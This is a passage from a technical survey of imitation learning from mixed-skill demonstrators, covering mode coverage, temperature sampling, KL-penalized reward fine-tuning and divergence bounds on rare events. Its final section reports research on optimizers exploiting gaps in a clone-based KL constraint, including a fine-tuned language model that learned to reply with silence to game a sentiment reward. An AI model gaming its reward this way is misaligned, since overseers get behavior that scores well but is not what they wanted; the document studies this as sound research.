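Pan, Lu and colleagues propose LEOS-IL, which learns from differences between demonstrators by training a classifier to predict which one produced each state-action pair. If one demonstrator follows the good policy 15 percent of the time and another 5 percent, a pair from the good policy is three times as likely to come from the better demonstrator. A pair from the bad policy is slightly more likely to come from the worse one, who follows that policy 95 percent of the time rather than 85. The method can therefore separate the two kinds of behavior even though one is rare, and it uses the result as a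 reward for reinforcement learning.

These differences don't show which kind is good. The algorithm may get the labels backwards, so someone has to check at least one of them. Pan, Lu and colleagues asked for five checks in their main experiments and found that a single check worked about as well. A few labels were also largely enough in Ess-InfoGAIL.

The designer also has to estimate how much of the data is good. On Ant, where the true figure was 10 percent, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757 when the method treated 20 percent as good. Guessing 5 percent did almost no harm. All six demonstrators shared one good policy and one bad one, which favored the method, since real people perform badly in different ways. If the demonstrators all had the same level of skill, the method would have no differences to learn from.

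Other methods use evidence of quality in the demonstrations themselves. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) weights actions with a value model that learns from retries, since people usually try again after something goes wrong. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to infer what people meant to do from their imperfect attempts. Neither approach needs good behavior to be common, but both need some sign of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Retries, for example, would not reveal reckless driving that ends without a crash, because the driver has no reason to try again.

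### The same in every run, different after retraining

A policy that learns to pass an obstacle on either side varies from run to run. If it uses each side as often as the demonstrators did, an observer knows the odds in advance, and retraining doesn't change them. A concentrated policy passes on the same side in every run, but retraining may change which side that is.

Suppose a covering policy goes left or right with equal probability on each run, while a concentrated policy always goes to the same side, with training equally likely to settle on either. An observer who knows only the training method has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the first run of either policy. Over ten runs, the total is 6.93 nats for the covering policy but still 0.69 for the concentrated one, because the observer can predict the other nine runs from the first.

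The difference matters more when the groups are not equally safe. In the earlier table, the careless group has a crash rate of 1 percent and the reckless group 20 percent. If nine trainings in ten keep the careless group and one in ten keeps the reckless group, the average crash rate is 2.9 percent. A policy that covered both groups in those proportions would have that rate after every training, but the concentrated policy has a rate of either 1 or 20 percent. If a company installs the concentrated policy from one training in a thousand cars, they will all have the same rate.

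However, a concentrated policy is easier to check. If it copied the reckless group, 20 test runs would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one crash. If a covering policy is reckless in 10 percent of its runs, testers need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a reckless one, and that run may not end in a crash. But test results for a concentrated policy are weak evidence about the next version, so someone has to repeat the test after each retraining.

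Experiments support the idea that results depend more on the random seed when a policy concentrates. Over three trainings on Sasaki and Yamashina's four robots, the standard deviation of the score was between 0.001 and 0.017 for plain cloning and between 0.18 and 0.31 for their method with a single policy. On HalfCheetah, for example, cloning scored 0.31 ± 0.01 and their method scored 0.51 ± 0.28. Combining five policies reduced the standard deviation to between 0.04 and 0.08.

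*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* reran the method on other tasks with five seeds and compared it with an equally large group of cloned policies. When a robot arm pushed an object to a target, average success was almost the same, 71 and 72 percent, but the standard deviation was 18 points for the reweighting method and 3 for cloning. The paper attributes the larger spread to noisy samples affecting the weights early in training. This fits the method's design, since later rounds amplify whatever the early ones favored.

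These figures measure how well the policies performed, not which behavior they kept. The most direct evidence of which behavior a policy keeps comes from the ten diffusion policies described earlier, whose preferred direction for turning a block varied with the seed. They were trained with a mode-covering objective, so this dependence on the seed doesn't require reverse KL.

### Measuring what the learner kept

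The simplest measure is mode coverage, the share of demonstrated modes that appear at least once in a set of test runs. It counts a mode used once the same as one used in half the runs, and its value depends on the number of runs. A mode with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a hundred runs.

D3IL uses *behavior entropy*, which takes frequencies into account. For K possible behaviors, it is

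−Σ v_k log v_k / log K

and ranges from 0, if the policy always does the same thing, to 1, if it uses all behaviors equally often. Jia, Blessing and colleagues collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations for each behavior, so on their data a score of 1 means that the learner has matched the demonstrators' shares. Their five tasks involve pushing, sorting and stacking objects as well as avoiding obstacles, and have between 2 and 24 behaviors each. Several people with different levels of experience supplied the data.

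When the groups are unequal, higher entropy is no longer always better. The table shows five learners whose demonstrators fall into groups with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

| Learner's shares | Mode coverage | Behavior entropy | Reverse KL from the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 10, 30, 60 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.51 |
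| 0, 0, 100 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 2.30 |

Behavior entropy is the same for a perfect copy and for a learner that swaps the shares of the largest and smallest groups. If the smallest group is reckless, the swap raises reckless runs from 10 to 60 percent. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) therefore added unbalanced versions of D3IL's data to test whether a learner reproduces a particular distribution of behaviors.

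Entropy over all runs can also be high when a policy follows a fixed rule. A car that always goes left from the left lane and right from the right lane may have a behavior entropy of 1, although its lane determines its choice. D3IL's *conditional behavior entropy* averages the entropy computed over repeated runs from each starting state, so the car would score 0.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) uses D3IL to compare its method with a cloned diffusion policy. On a stacking task, the cloned policy had fairly high entropy for the third block even though it often failed with the first two. The paper suggests that the policy's actions were random by then, so entropy is informative only alongside the success rate. The paper also reports Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the learner's distribution into the demonstrators'. These distances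 compare the states visited and the time taken, so they can detect differences in style within a single mode.

All the measures based on counting need someone to define the modes in advance, which is hard for most human data.

Detecting off-support behavior requires a model of what the demonstrators do. *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* (Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2023) fits a mixture of Gaussians to all the demonstrated states and computes the average likelihood of the states in a new trajectory. In its illustration, a trajectory that strays from the demonstrations scores 0.25 and one that stays close scores 0.78. One could set a threshold and report the share of runs that score below it. But this test ignores actions and the order of states, so it would not detect a run that passes one obstacle like a careful driver and the next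 like a reckless one. It may also flag a good demonstrator whose route is rare.

Some benchmarks reward behavior outside the demonstrated range. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) want a robot that has seen others run at 1 and 3 meters per second to be able to run at 4. This is useful if, as they assume, every demonstrator is good at the task, but a learner that does well on such a test is less limited to what its demonstrators did.

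Measuring variation across retrainings requires training the policy several times and recording each version's shares. The spread in average reward is not enough, because a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right can earn the same reward. A small number of trainings can also miss a rare outcome. Most of these experiments used five, and if one training in ten keeps the reckless group, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five will.

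## Narrowing a cloned policy after training

A designer who wants a policy narrower than the pool of demonstrators can clone all of them with forward KL and choose among their behaviors after training, instead of narrowing the policy through the training objective. The choice can then depend on an operator's request or a reward rather than on which group supplied the most data. However, the simplest method, lowering the sampling temperature, still favors the most common behaviors in the data.

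### Lowering the temperature

A designer can set a *temperature* T when drawing actions from a trained policy. If the policy gives action a the probability p(a), sampling at temperature T uses

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the policy's action probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more probable actions, and as T approaches zero the policy always takes the most probable one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting sharpens the probabilities in the same way, but changing the temperature requires no retraining, and the designer can do it at any time.

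Setting T = 0.5 lowers the memoryless clone's rate of reckless decisions from 2 to 0.04 percent, and the share of 100-decision runs with at least one reckless decision from 87 to 4 percent. It has almost no effect at the bend at 150 km/h, where reckless drivers supplied slightly more than half of the data.

A low temperature can make the clone better than any of its demonstrators when most of them choose the right action. Suppose three drivers face the same three hazards, and each driver always mishandles a different one and handles the other two correctly. Each driver is right two-thirds of the time, and so is the plain clone. But two of the three drivers handle each hazard correctly, so a clone that always takes the most common action handles all three correctly. If all the drivers make the same mistake at the same hazard, that clone makes it every time too.

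*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If all demonstrators contribute equally in every state, the plain clone's expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best one's. A low temperature acts as a majority vote. At low enough temperatures, the clone beats its best demonstrator exactly when a policy that always takes the most common action would. The paper's temperature formula differs slightly from the one above but has the same limit at zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues leave open the case of unequal contributions, where even a plain clone might beat the best demonstrator, for example if the drivers who handle a hazard well supply most of the data there.

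"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tests whether sampling at a low temperature lets a cloned policy outperform its demonstrators at chess. The networks had 50 million parameters and were trained on transcripts of human games from Lichess. Each network saw only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and its input was the list of moves, without the board or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators.

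For the weakest pool, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, as estimated by a strong chess engine. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points. This is consistent with weak players usually making reasonable moves but sometimes blundering, each in their own way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest pool didn't benefit because a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500 who makes them. They found less variety in the stronger pool's moves, as this explanation requires. However, they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and players may also agree because they have all found the right move. A small network that never sees the board might also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever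 its training data. Results from three networks aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the proof is better evidence than the chess ratings that a majority vote doesn't remove shared errors.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising (the removal of individual errors), skill selection, and skill generalization. Lowering the temperature suppresses rare actions whether they reflect errors or skill, so it may remove both.

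### Choosing a mode through the noise

A flow policy turns noise into an action without computing the action's probability, so the temperature formula doesn't apply to it directly. But an ideal flow policy maps a separate region of noise to each mode, as described earlier, so an operator who knew the regions could select a mode by choosing noise from its region.

Ma and colleagues tried this on an ordinary flow policy for a navigation task with four routes. They recorded the starting noise of 1,000 runs and averaged it for each route. Then they drew new noise around each average and counted how often the policy took the intended route.

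| Intended route | Share of successful runs with ordinary noise | Share of runs with noise centered on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 28% | 34% |
| 4 | 26% | 56% |

The regions exist, but they overlap too much for reliable control. Noise centered on route 2 led to route 1 more often than to route 2.

Their method, MOSS, separates the regions during training. Someone first labels each demonstration with its mode. The method then draws the noise for each mode from its own bell curve, and one shared network learns to turn this noise into actions without receiving the label. A small additional model estimates how much the modes differ at each moment of the task. MOSS moves the bell curves apart where the modes differ, as at a junction, and merges them where everyone does the same thing, which lets the modes share data.

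In simulation, MOSS did only slightly better than a flow policy that received the mode label as an input, but on a real robot the difference was large. The table shows how often each policy completed the task in the requested way, over 20 attempts per request.

| Request | Flow policy with label as input | MOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the left cup | 15% | 95% |
| Grasp the right cup | 85% | 100% |
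| Pick the radish first | 0% | 80% |
| Pick the corn first | 60% | 65% |
| Open the lower drawer | 85% | 90% |
| Open the upper drawer | 0% | 75% |

The ordinary policy mostly ignored one of the two labels in each task. Amplifying the label's influence raised the 15 percent rate to 65 percent, but it raised the two zero rates only to 20 and 25 percent and made the robot fail more often. MOSS completed the task in the wrong way in only about 1 percent of runs. When it missed a request, the robot had nearly always failed the task itself, and the results don't show which mode the robot attempted in those runs.

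MOSS also recovers rare modes. With 10 demonstrations of one mode and 90 of the other, it followed requests for the rare mode more than 90 percent of the time in simulation. The mix of behaviors in the demonstrations therefore needn't determine how often the finished policy uses each one. However, the designer must know the modes and label them before training, and the modes must be discrete, so MOSS can't handle continuous traits like speed.

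A reward can replace the operator. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, leave the cloned policy unchanged and train a second, much smaller policy to choose the clone's input noise. In some cases this raised a real robot's success rate from 20 to 90 percent in fewer than 50 runs. The method only has to supply noise and observe the resulting action, so it works without access to the clone's weights.

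However, the narrowed policy may not stay within the range of the demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the clone matches its demonstrators only if the noise has its usual distribution. A policy rewarded only for speed could learn to pick the few noise values that steer it between left and right, straight at the obstacle, if that were the fastest route.

### Adding a reward to the clone

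Language-model developers usually narrow a clone by changing its weights. They fine-tune it to earn a reward, with the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from the original. Write π₀ for the clone, r(y) for the reward of a run or answer y, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the reverse KL from the new policy to the clone. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

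J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator doesn't sum to one over all y. Dividing it by its sum Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the clone with each behavior reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use this identity to connect reward fine-tuning with reverse KL.

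People often blame the reverse KL for the loss of variety that follows such fine-tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target π* is the main culprit. A flexible policy can match π* whichever direction of KL it minimizes, but if π* has only one mode, so will the policy. For any two behaviors,

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

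The probability ratio therefore grows exponentially with the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 10⁴³.

One might hope to keep more variety by penalizing the forward KL, KL(π₀ || π), instead. This changes the target to

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the resulting updates are not those of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mode-covering doesn't carry over.

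For example, take a pool with 60 percent careless, 30 percent expert and 10 percent reckless drivers, and suppose their driving earns rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The two formulas give these shares:

| β | Penalty | Careless | Expert | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 61.7% | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 | Forward KL | 60.8% | 33.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0.0009% |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 39.8% | 59.2% | 1.0% |
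| 0.01 | Reverse KL | 0.009% | 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 5.8% | 94.1% | 0.1% |

As β falls, the policy concentrates on the experts under both penalties, but more slowly under forward KL. Reckless driving also disappears more slowly, and at β = 0.1 it remains about a thousand times as common as under reverse KL. Unlike reverse KL, forward KL also doesn't confine the policy to behavior the clone produces, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a bounded policy. If some other behavior earns a higher reward than anything the clone does, the forward-KL optimum may include it.

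Concentration helps in this example because the reward model correctly ranks the experts highest. If it overrated careless driving by 0.2, the same calculation at β = 0.01 would give a policy that drives carelessly almost all the time.

### Equal rewards and rare good behavior

Many rewards record only success or failure, so behaviors of different quality can earn the same reward. Under the formula, two behaviors with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the clone, at any β and under either penalty. If careless and expert driving both earn 1, and careless driving was twice as common in the clone, it stays twice as common however long training continues.

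A pass/fail reward also doesn't remove recklessness that happens to end well. Suppose a driver's actions fully determine whether a run ends in a crash, and the reward is 1 for every run without one. In the earlier examples, careless drivers crash in 1 percent of runs, experts in 0.1 percent and reckless drivers in 20 percent. Even if fine-tuning eliminates every crash, the reckless style falls only from 10 percent of runs to 8.2 percent.

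GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated the loss of variety by asking a 3-billion-parameter language model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula explains why training doesn't correct an existing imbalance, but it predicts that the original ratio will persist, not that one answer will disappear. Something in the training process must cause the additional loss, as in adversarial imitation, where policies also lose modes that their objective would preserve.

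Their repair, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers have the same probability in the target. The designer sets a threshold for "good". Among the good answers, the method picks the one that the clone finds most probable, called the anchor z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

Rare good answers get a bonus that exactly offsets their rarity, and rewards below the threshold don't change. With a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, careless driving is the anchor and the reward for expert driving becomes 0.97. Each then makes up about half of the target, and reckless driving almost none. The target no longer favors expert over careless driving, because the method gives everything above the threshold the same probability. With a threshold of 0.95, only expert driving would count as good, so no reward would change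 and the target would again be 42 percent careless and 58 percent expert.

On the integer task, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often, with no loss of correctness. The evidence from harder tasks is more mixed. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on creative questions. A reward model not used in training scored the answers, and the number of distinct answers measures variety. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods.

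| Model | Score | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA improved the scores. The forward-KL version also gave clearly more distinct answers than GRPO and RLOO, but the reverse-KL version's gain was at most about one standard error (roughly 0.25). Neither version restored semantic diversity. In drug design, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, while broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

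*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disputes that the divergence is secondary, arguing that researchers have overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a way to preserve variety. The driving table gives this view some support, since at β = 0.01 the forward KL keeps careless driving at 5.8 percent instead of 0.009 percent. But Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that neither a KL nor a Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed weight can prevent concentration once the gap between the two highest rewards is large enough relative to β. In their experiments, language models eventually lost accuracy abruptly whether they were trained with either penalty or with none.

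*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to maximizing average reward. The penalty counteracts this pressure but leaves its source in place. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. Applied to the three groups of drivers without a penalty, this would give 47 percent careless, 53 percent expert and no reckless driving. But a behavior that earned a reward of 0.2 would still take up about a tenth of the runs, so the method preserves mediocre behavior as well as good alternatives.

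### A game agent cloned from thousands of matches

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, carried out the whole sequence on *Bleeding Edge*, an online team game. They cloned 9,875 hours of play from 8,788 matches without filtering the players, and they note that such an agent also learns from novices and malicious players. They tested the agent on a choice that takes about ten seconds at the start of a match, when a player runs across an island to one of three pads (left, middle or right), each of which launches the player to a different part of the map. They wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

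The cloned agent reached a pad in 56 percent of runs and, like the human players, favored the middle one. Further cloning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised the rate to 89 percent and made the agent choose the pads more evenly. The researchers then ranked the agent's own runs, putting those that ended at the preferred pad first, then those that ended at another pad, then failures, with faster runs ahead of slower ones. A reward model trained on these rankings predicted more than 90 percent of new comparisons correctly after about 100 examples. The agent then practiced for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, and the reward model scored each one.

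This worked for the left pad, but the success rate for the right pad reached only about 40 percent. The pads seemed equally difficult, but the agent started each run from one of four points, and only 1 percent of its earlier successes at the right pad had begun from the two on the right-hand side. So in half of the practice runs, it almost never did what the reward was meant to reinforce.

The extra round of cloning had caused the gap. When Jelley and colleagues started from the original, broader clone, they could train it toward either side more evenly, although its final success rate was lower. They solved the problem by adding a step before the practice stage, in which they cloned the top 20 percent of the agent's own runs, as ranked by the reward model. The agent then learned to use the right pad reliably in the same amount of practice.

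The experiment supports covering many behaviors first, because a reward can reinforce only what the policy sometimes does. It also shows that a balanced total can hide a gap, since the agent used all three pads about equally often overall. But the rankings came from a program that knew which pad each run had reached. Human judges would make mistakes and have to notice much subtler differences than left and right. The researchers found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they updated only the network's last layer, so the experiment doesn't test the formula for π*.

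### What narrowing leaves in place

A broad clone is also a better reference for the KL penalty. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that training becomes unstable when a cloned policy's action distribution is too narrow, even if its actions are good on average. If the clone steers 10 degrees left on average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, shifting the whole distribution by 1 degree produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the same shift produces a divergence of 50 nats.

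A drawback of fine-tuning with a reverse-KL penalty is that it doesn't fully remove any behavior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the original policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and presents this as protection against mode collapse, but the same property also preserves reckless driving. In the driving example with β = 0.1, the reckless share fell to 0.0009 percent. Fine-tuning that policy again with the same β and a new reward that favored reckless over expert driving by 1.1 would make the two equally common. If the first round had reduced the reckless share to exactly zero, no reward could bring it back under the formula, though real training might still rediscover it.

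Unusual inputs may bring back unwanted behavior without further training. A policy narrowed toward careful driving will seldom approach the bend at 150 km/h during practice, so the reward does little to change its behavior there. If a brake fault or a steep hill later brings the car to the bend that fast, the policy may still act like the pool, in which about half of the decisions at that speed were reckless. A clone whose input includes its own history has a similar weakness, because a few reckless actions, whatever caused them, are evidence that it is continuing a reckless driver's run. Lowering the temperature doesn't help in either case if recklessness is the most common response to that input.

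This problem is more obvious when an operator controls the policy through its noise. If the policy learned a crash as a mode, the operator or anyone else with access to the noise can request that crash, just as they can request the left-hand route.

Removing the reckless drivers' runs before cloning would avoid much of this, and a designer who can reliably recognize those runs has little reason to keep them. But the designer has only one chance to filter, before anyone has seen the policy act, and filtering discards whatever else those runs contained. If only the reckless drivers ever recovered from a skid, the filtered clone will have no recovery behavior for a later reward to reinforce.

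## What a small divergence guarantees about actions no demonstrator would take

People who want a bounded agent usually have particular events in mind, such as a car driving onto the pavement. A divergence is a single number covering all behavior, but we can derive from it a limit on how often the learner causes any one event.

### From a divergence to the probability of one event

Label each run "yes" if the event happens in it and "no" if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of "yes" under the demonstrators and q its probability under the learner. The *data-processing inequality* states that an f-divergence can't increase when we process both sets of runs in the same way, and labeling is one such process. The divergence between whole trajectories is therefore at least as large as the divergence between the labels:

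Forward KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Reverse KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a learner's trajectories have a divergence of 0.05 nats from the demonstrators', and the demonstrators never cause some event. The forward bound then reduces to −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the learner causes the event, so q can be as high as 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent. The reverse bound is infinite for any q above zero, so a learner with a finite reverse KL never causes the event.

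The table gives the highest rate that each direction permits at 0.05 nats. The last column is for a cap on the likelihood ratio, explained below.

| Demonstrators' rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ratio cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.9% | 0.36% | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in a million | 4.9% | 0.64% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in a thousand | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 4% |

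A learner can reach these limits by causing the event at the stated rate and otherwise behaving exactly like the demonstrators. Most learners will stay well below them, but we can't identify which ones from the divergence alone.

Reverse KL is much stricter when the demonstrators never cause the event, but no finite set of recordings can establish that they never do. If they cause it once in a million runs, the learner may cause it in up to 0.64 percent of runs, which is 6,400 times as often. Making the event a thousand times rarer among the demonstrators only lowers this limit to 0.36 percent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their rate. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.05 nats allows a rate of nearly 14 percent for an event that no demonstrator causes.

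A divergence of 0.05 nats is also very small for a whole run. If the learner diverges by 0.05 nats at each of 100 decisions, the total is 5 nats. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrators could then have a probability of up to 99.3 percent under the learner if the 5 nats are forward KL, or 41 percent if they are reverse KL. The memoryless clone in the reckless-driver example had a forward KL of 9.7 nats per run, which is large enough that the bound rules out almost nothing.

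### Capping the ratio

A designer could instead require that no trajectory be more than c times as likely under the learner as under the demonstrators. Adding up all the trajectories that contain an event gives

q ≤ c × p

With c = 2, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrators has at most a two-in-a-million chance under the learned policy. A cap of c also limits the reverse KL to at most log c, but a small reverse KL doesn't imply a small cap. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare event adds little to it, while a cap limits the ratio on every trajectory.

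A cap still lets the learner drop modes. If 49 percent of the drivers pass the obstacle on the left, a car that always does so satisfies any cap of at least 1/0.49, or about 2.04. Caps on single decisions also multiply over a run. If the learner may exceed the demonstrators' probabilities by 5 percent at each of 100 decisions, some trajectories can become about 131 times as likely as they are under the demonstrators.

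None of these limits prevents harm that the demonstrators themselves cause. A perfect copy of the hundred drivers has zero divergence and a ratio of one everywhere, but it still crashes 20,000 times in a million runs.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Enforcing a ratio cap seems to require the demonstrators' probabilities. Cohen and colleagues, whose imitator appeared briefly in the first section, come close to a cap without knowing them. The design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* works as follows:

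1. List the policies that the demonstrator might be following and give each a prior weight.
2. Update the weights by Bayes' rule after every action that the demonstrator chooses.
3. Go down the list from the highest weight, and keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies above it.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
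5. These probabilities may add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose two policies remain. One goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.4, and never chooses to crash. The other goes left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.4, and chooses to crash with probability 0.1. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.4, never chooses to crash, and asks with probability 0.1.

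If the true policy is among those kept, the imitator never picks an action without asking more often than the demonstrator would pick it. Including the actions the demonstrator picks when asked, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ is at most 0.1 percent at each of 100 decisions, no event in that run is more than about 1.11 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator made every decision.

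The theorems describe how often this favorable case holds and what it costs. Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and A the number of possible actions. The true policy remains among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and the probabilities of asking satisfy

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = A (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over an unlimited lifetime, so the imitator must ask less and less often, though it might never stop. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million decisions.

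The main theorem concerns an event that the demonstrator would cause with probability p within t steps. While the true policy remains among those kept, the imitator's probability of causing it is at most

t² s / [log(t² s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

This limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are three actions, the true policy starts with half the prior weight, and α is 0.005, so the true policy has a 99 percent chance of always being kept. Then s is about 1.4 billion, and over 100 decisions the limit falls below 100 percent only if p is less than about 10^(−10,000). The theorem proves that a guarantee is possible in very general environments, but it doesn't provide a usable number.

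The guarantee is stronger for events that the demonstrator would *never* cause. The imitator can cause such an event only if it discards the true policy, so in this example the probability that it ever causes one is at most 1 percent.

In a small simulation where s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the worst case. It copied a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, with about half a million possible policies for the agent. Over 20 trials, it averaged 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked a question on roughly 4 percent of those steps.

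The simulation was designed to meet the theory's assumptions. Its list of policies contained the true one, which is rarely realistic when the demonstrators are people. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for choosing α, because the right value depends on w, which is unknown. They also assume that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it and that the demonstrator is always available.

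The imitator asks a question when its models of the demonstrator pool differ from one another. Disagreement among the demonstrators themselves doesn't trigger a question. If the drivers' crash rate is 2 percent under every plausible model, the imitator crashes in 2 percent of runs without asking anyone.

### When a clone is the reference for a KL penalty

Reward fine-tuning often limits the reverse KL from the new policy to a clone, and the clone usually has a small forward KL from the demonstrators. Together, these don't limit the reverse KL from the new policy to the demonstrators. Suppose no driver ever goes onto the pavement, but a clone with a forward KL of 0.05 does so in 4.9 percent of runs. A policy that drives onto the pavement in every run can have a reverse KL of only log(1/0.049), or about 3.0 nats, to the clone, although its reverse KL to the drivers is infinite.

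In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a strong optimizer will find and use such gaps. Their main theorem is about an idealized clone, a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It must consider the hypothesis that the demonstrator acts normally until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the program for this behavior is only slightly longer than the program for normal behavior. The recordings can't count against this hypothesis, because they don't contain the event.

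If this hypothesis takes 20 extra bits of program, the clone gives it a weight of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent that waits for the event and then acts on the hypothesis has a total KL divergence from the clone of at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the paper proves that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

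Real clones aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, so the researchers also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a copy fine-tuned with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies played a teacher. They set a fixed limit on the teacher's total KL divergence over the conversation instead of using the usual KL penalty, which had been hard to tune. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the silence added little KL divergence once it had begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

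With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the clone does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the clone but further than that from the people whose text the clone had learned from. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's better than the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. The experiment confirms that an optimizer can exploit simple behavior that a clone fails to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the theorem's further claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple.

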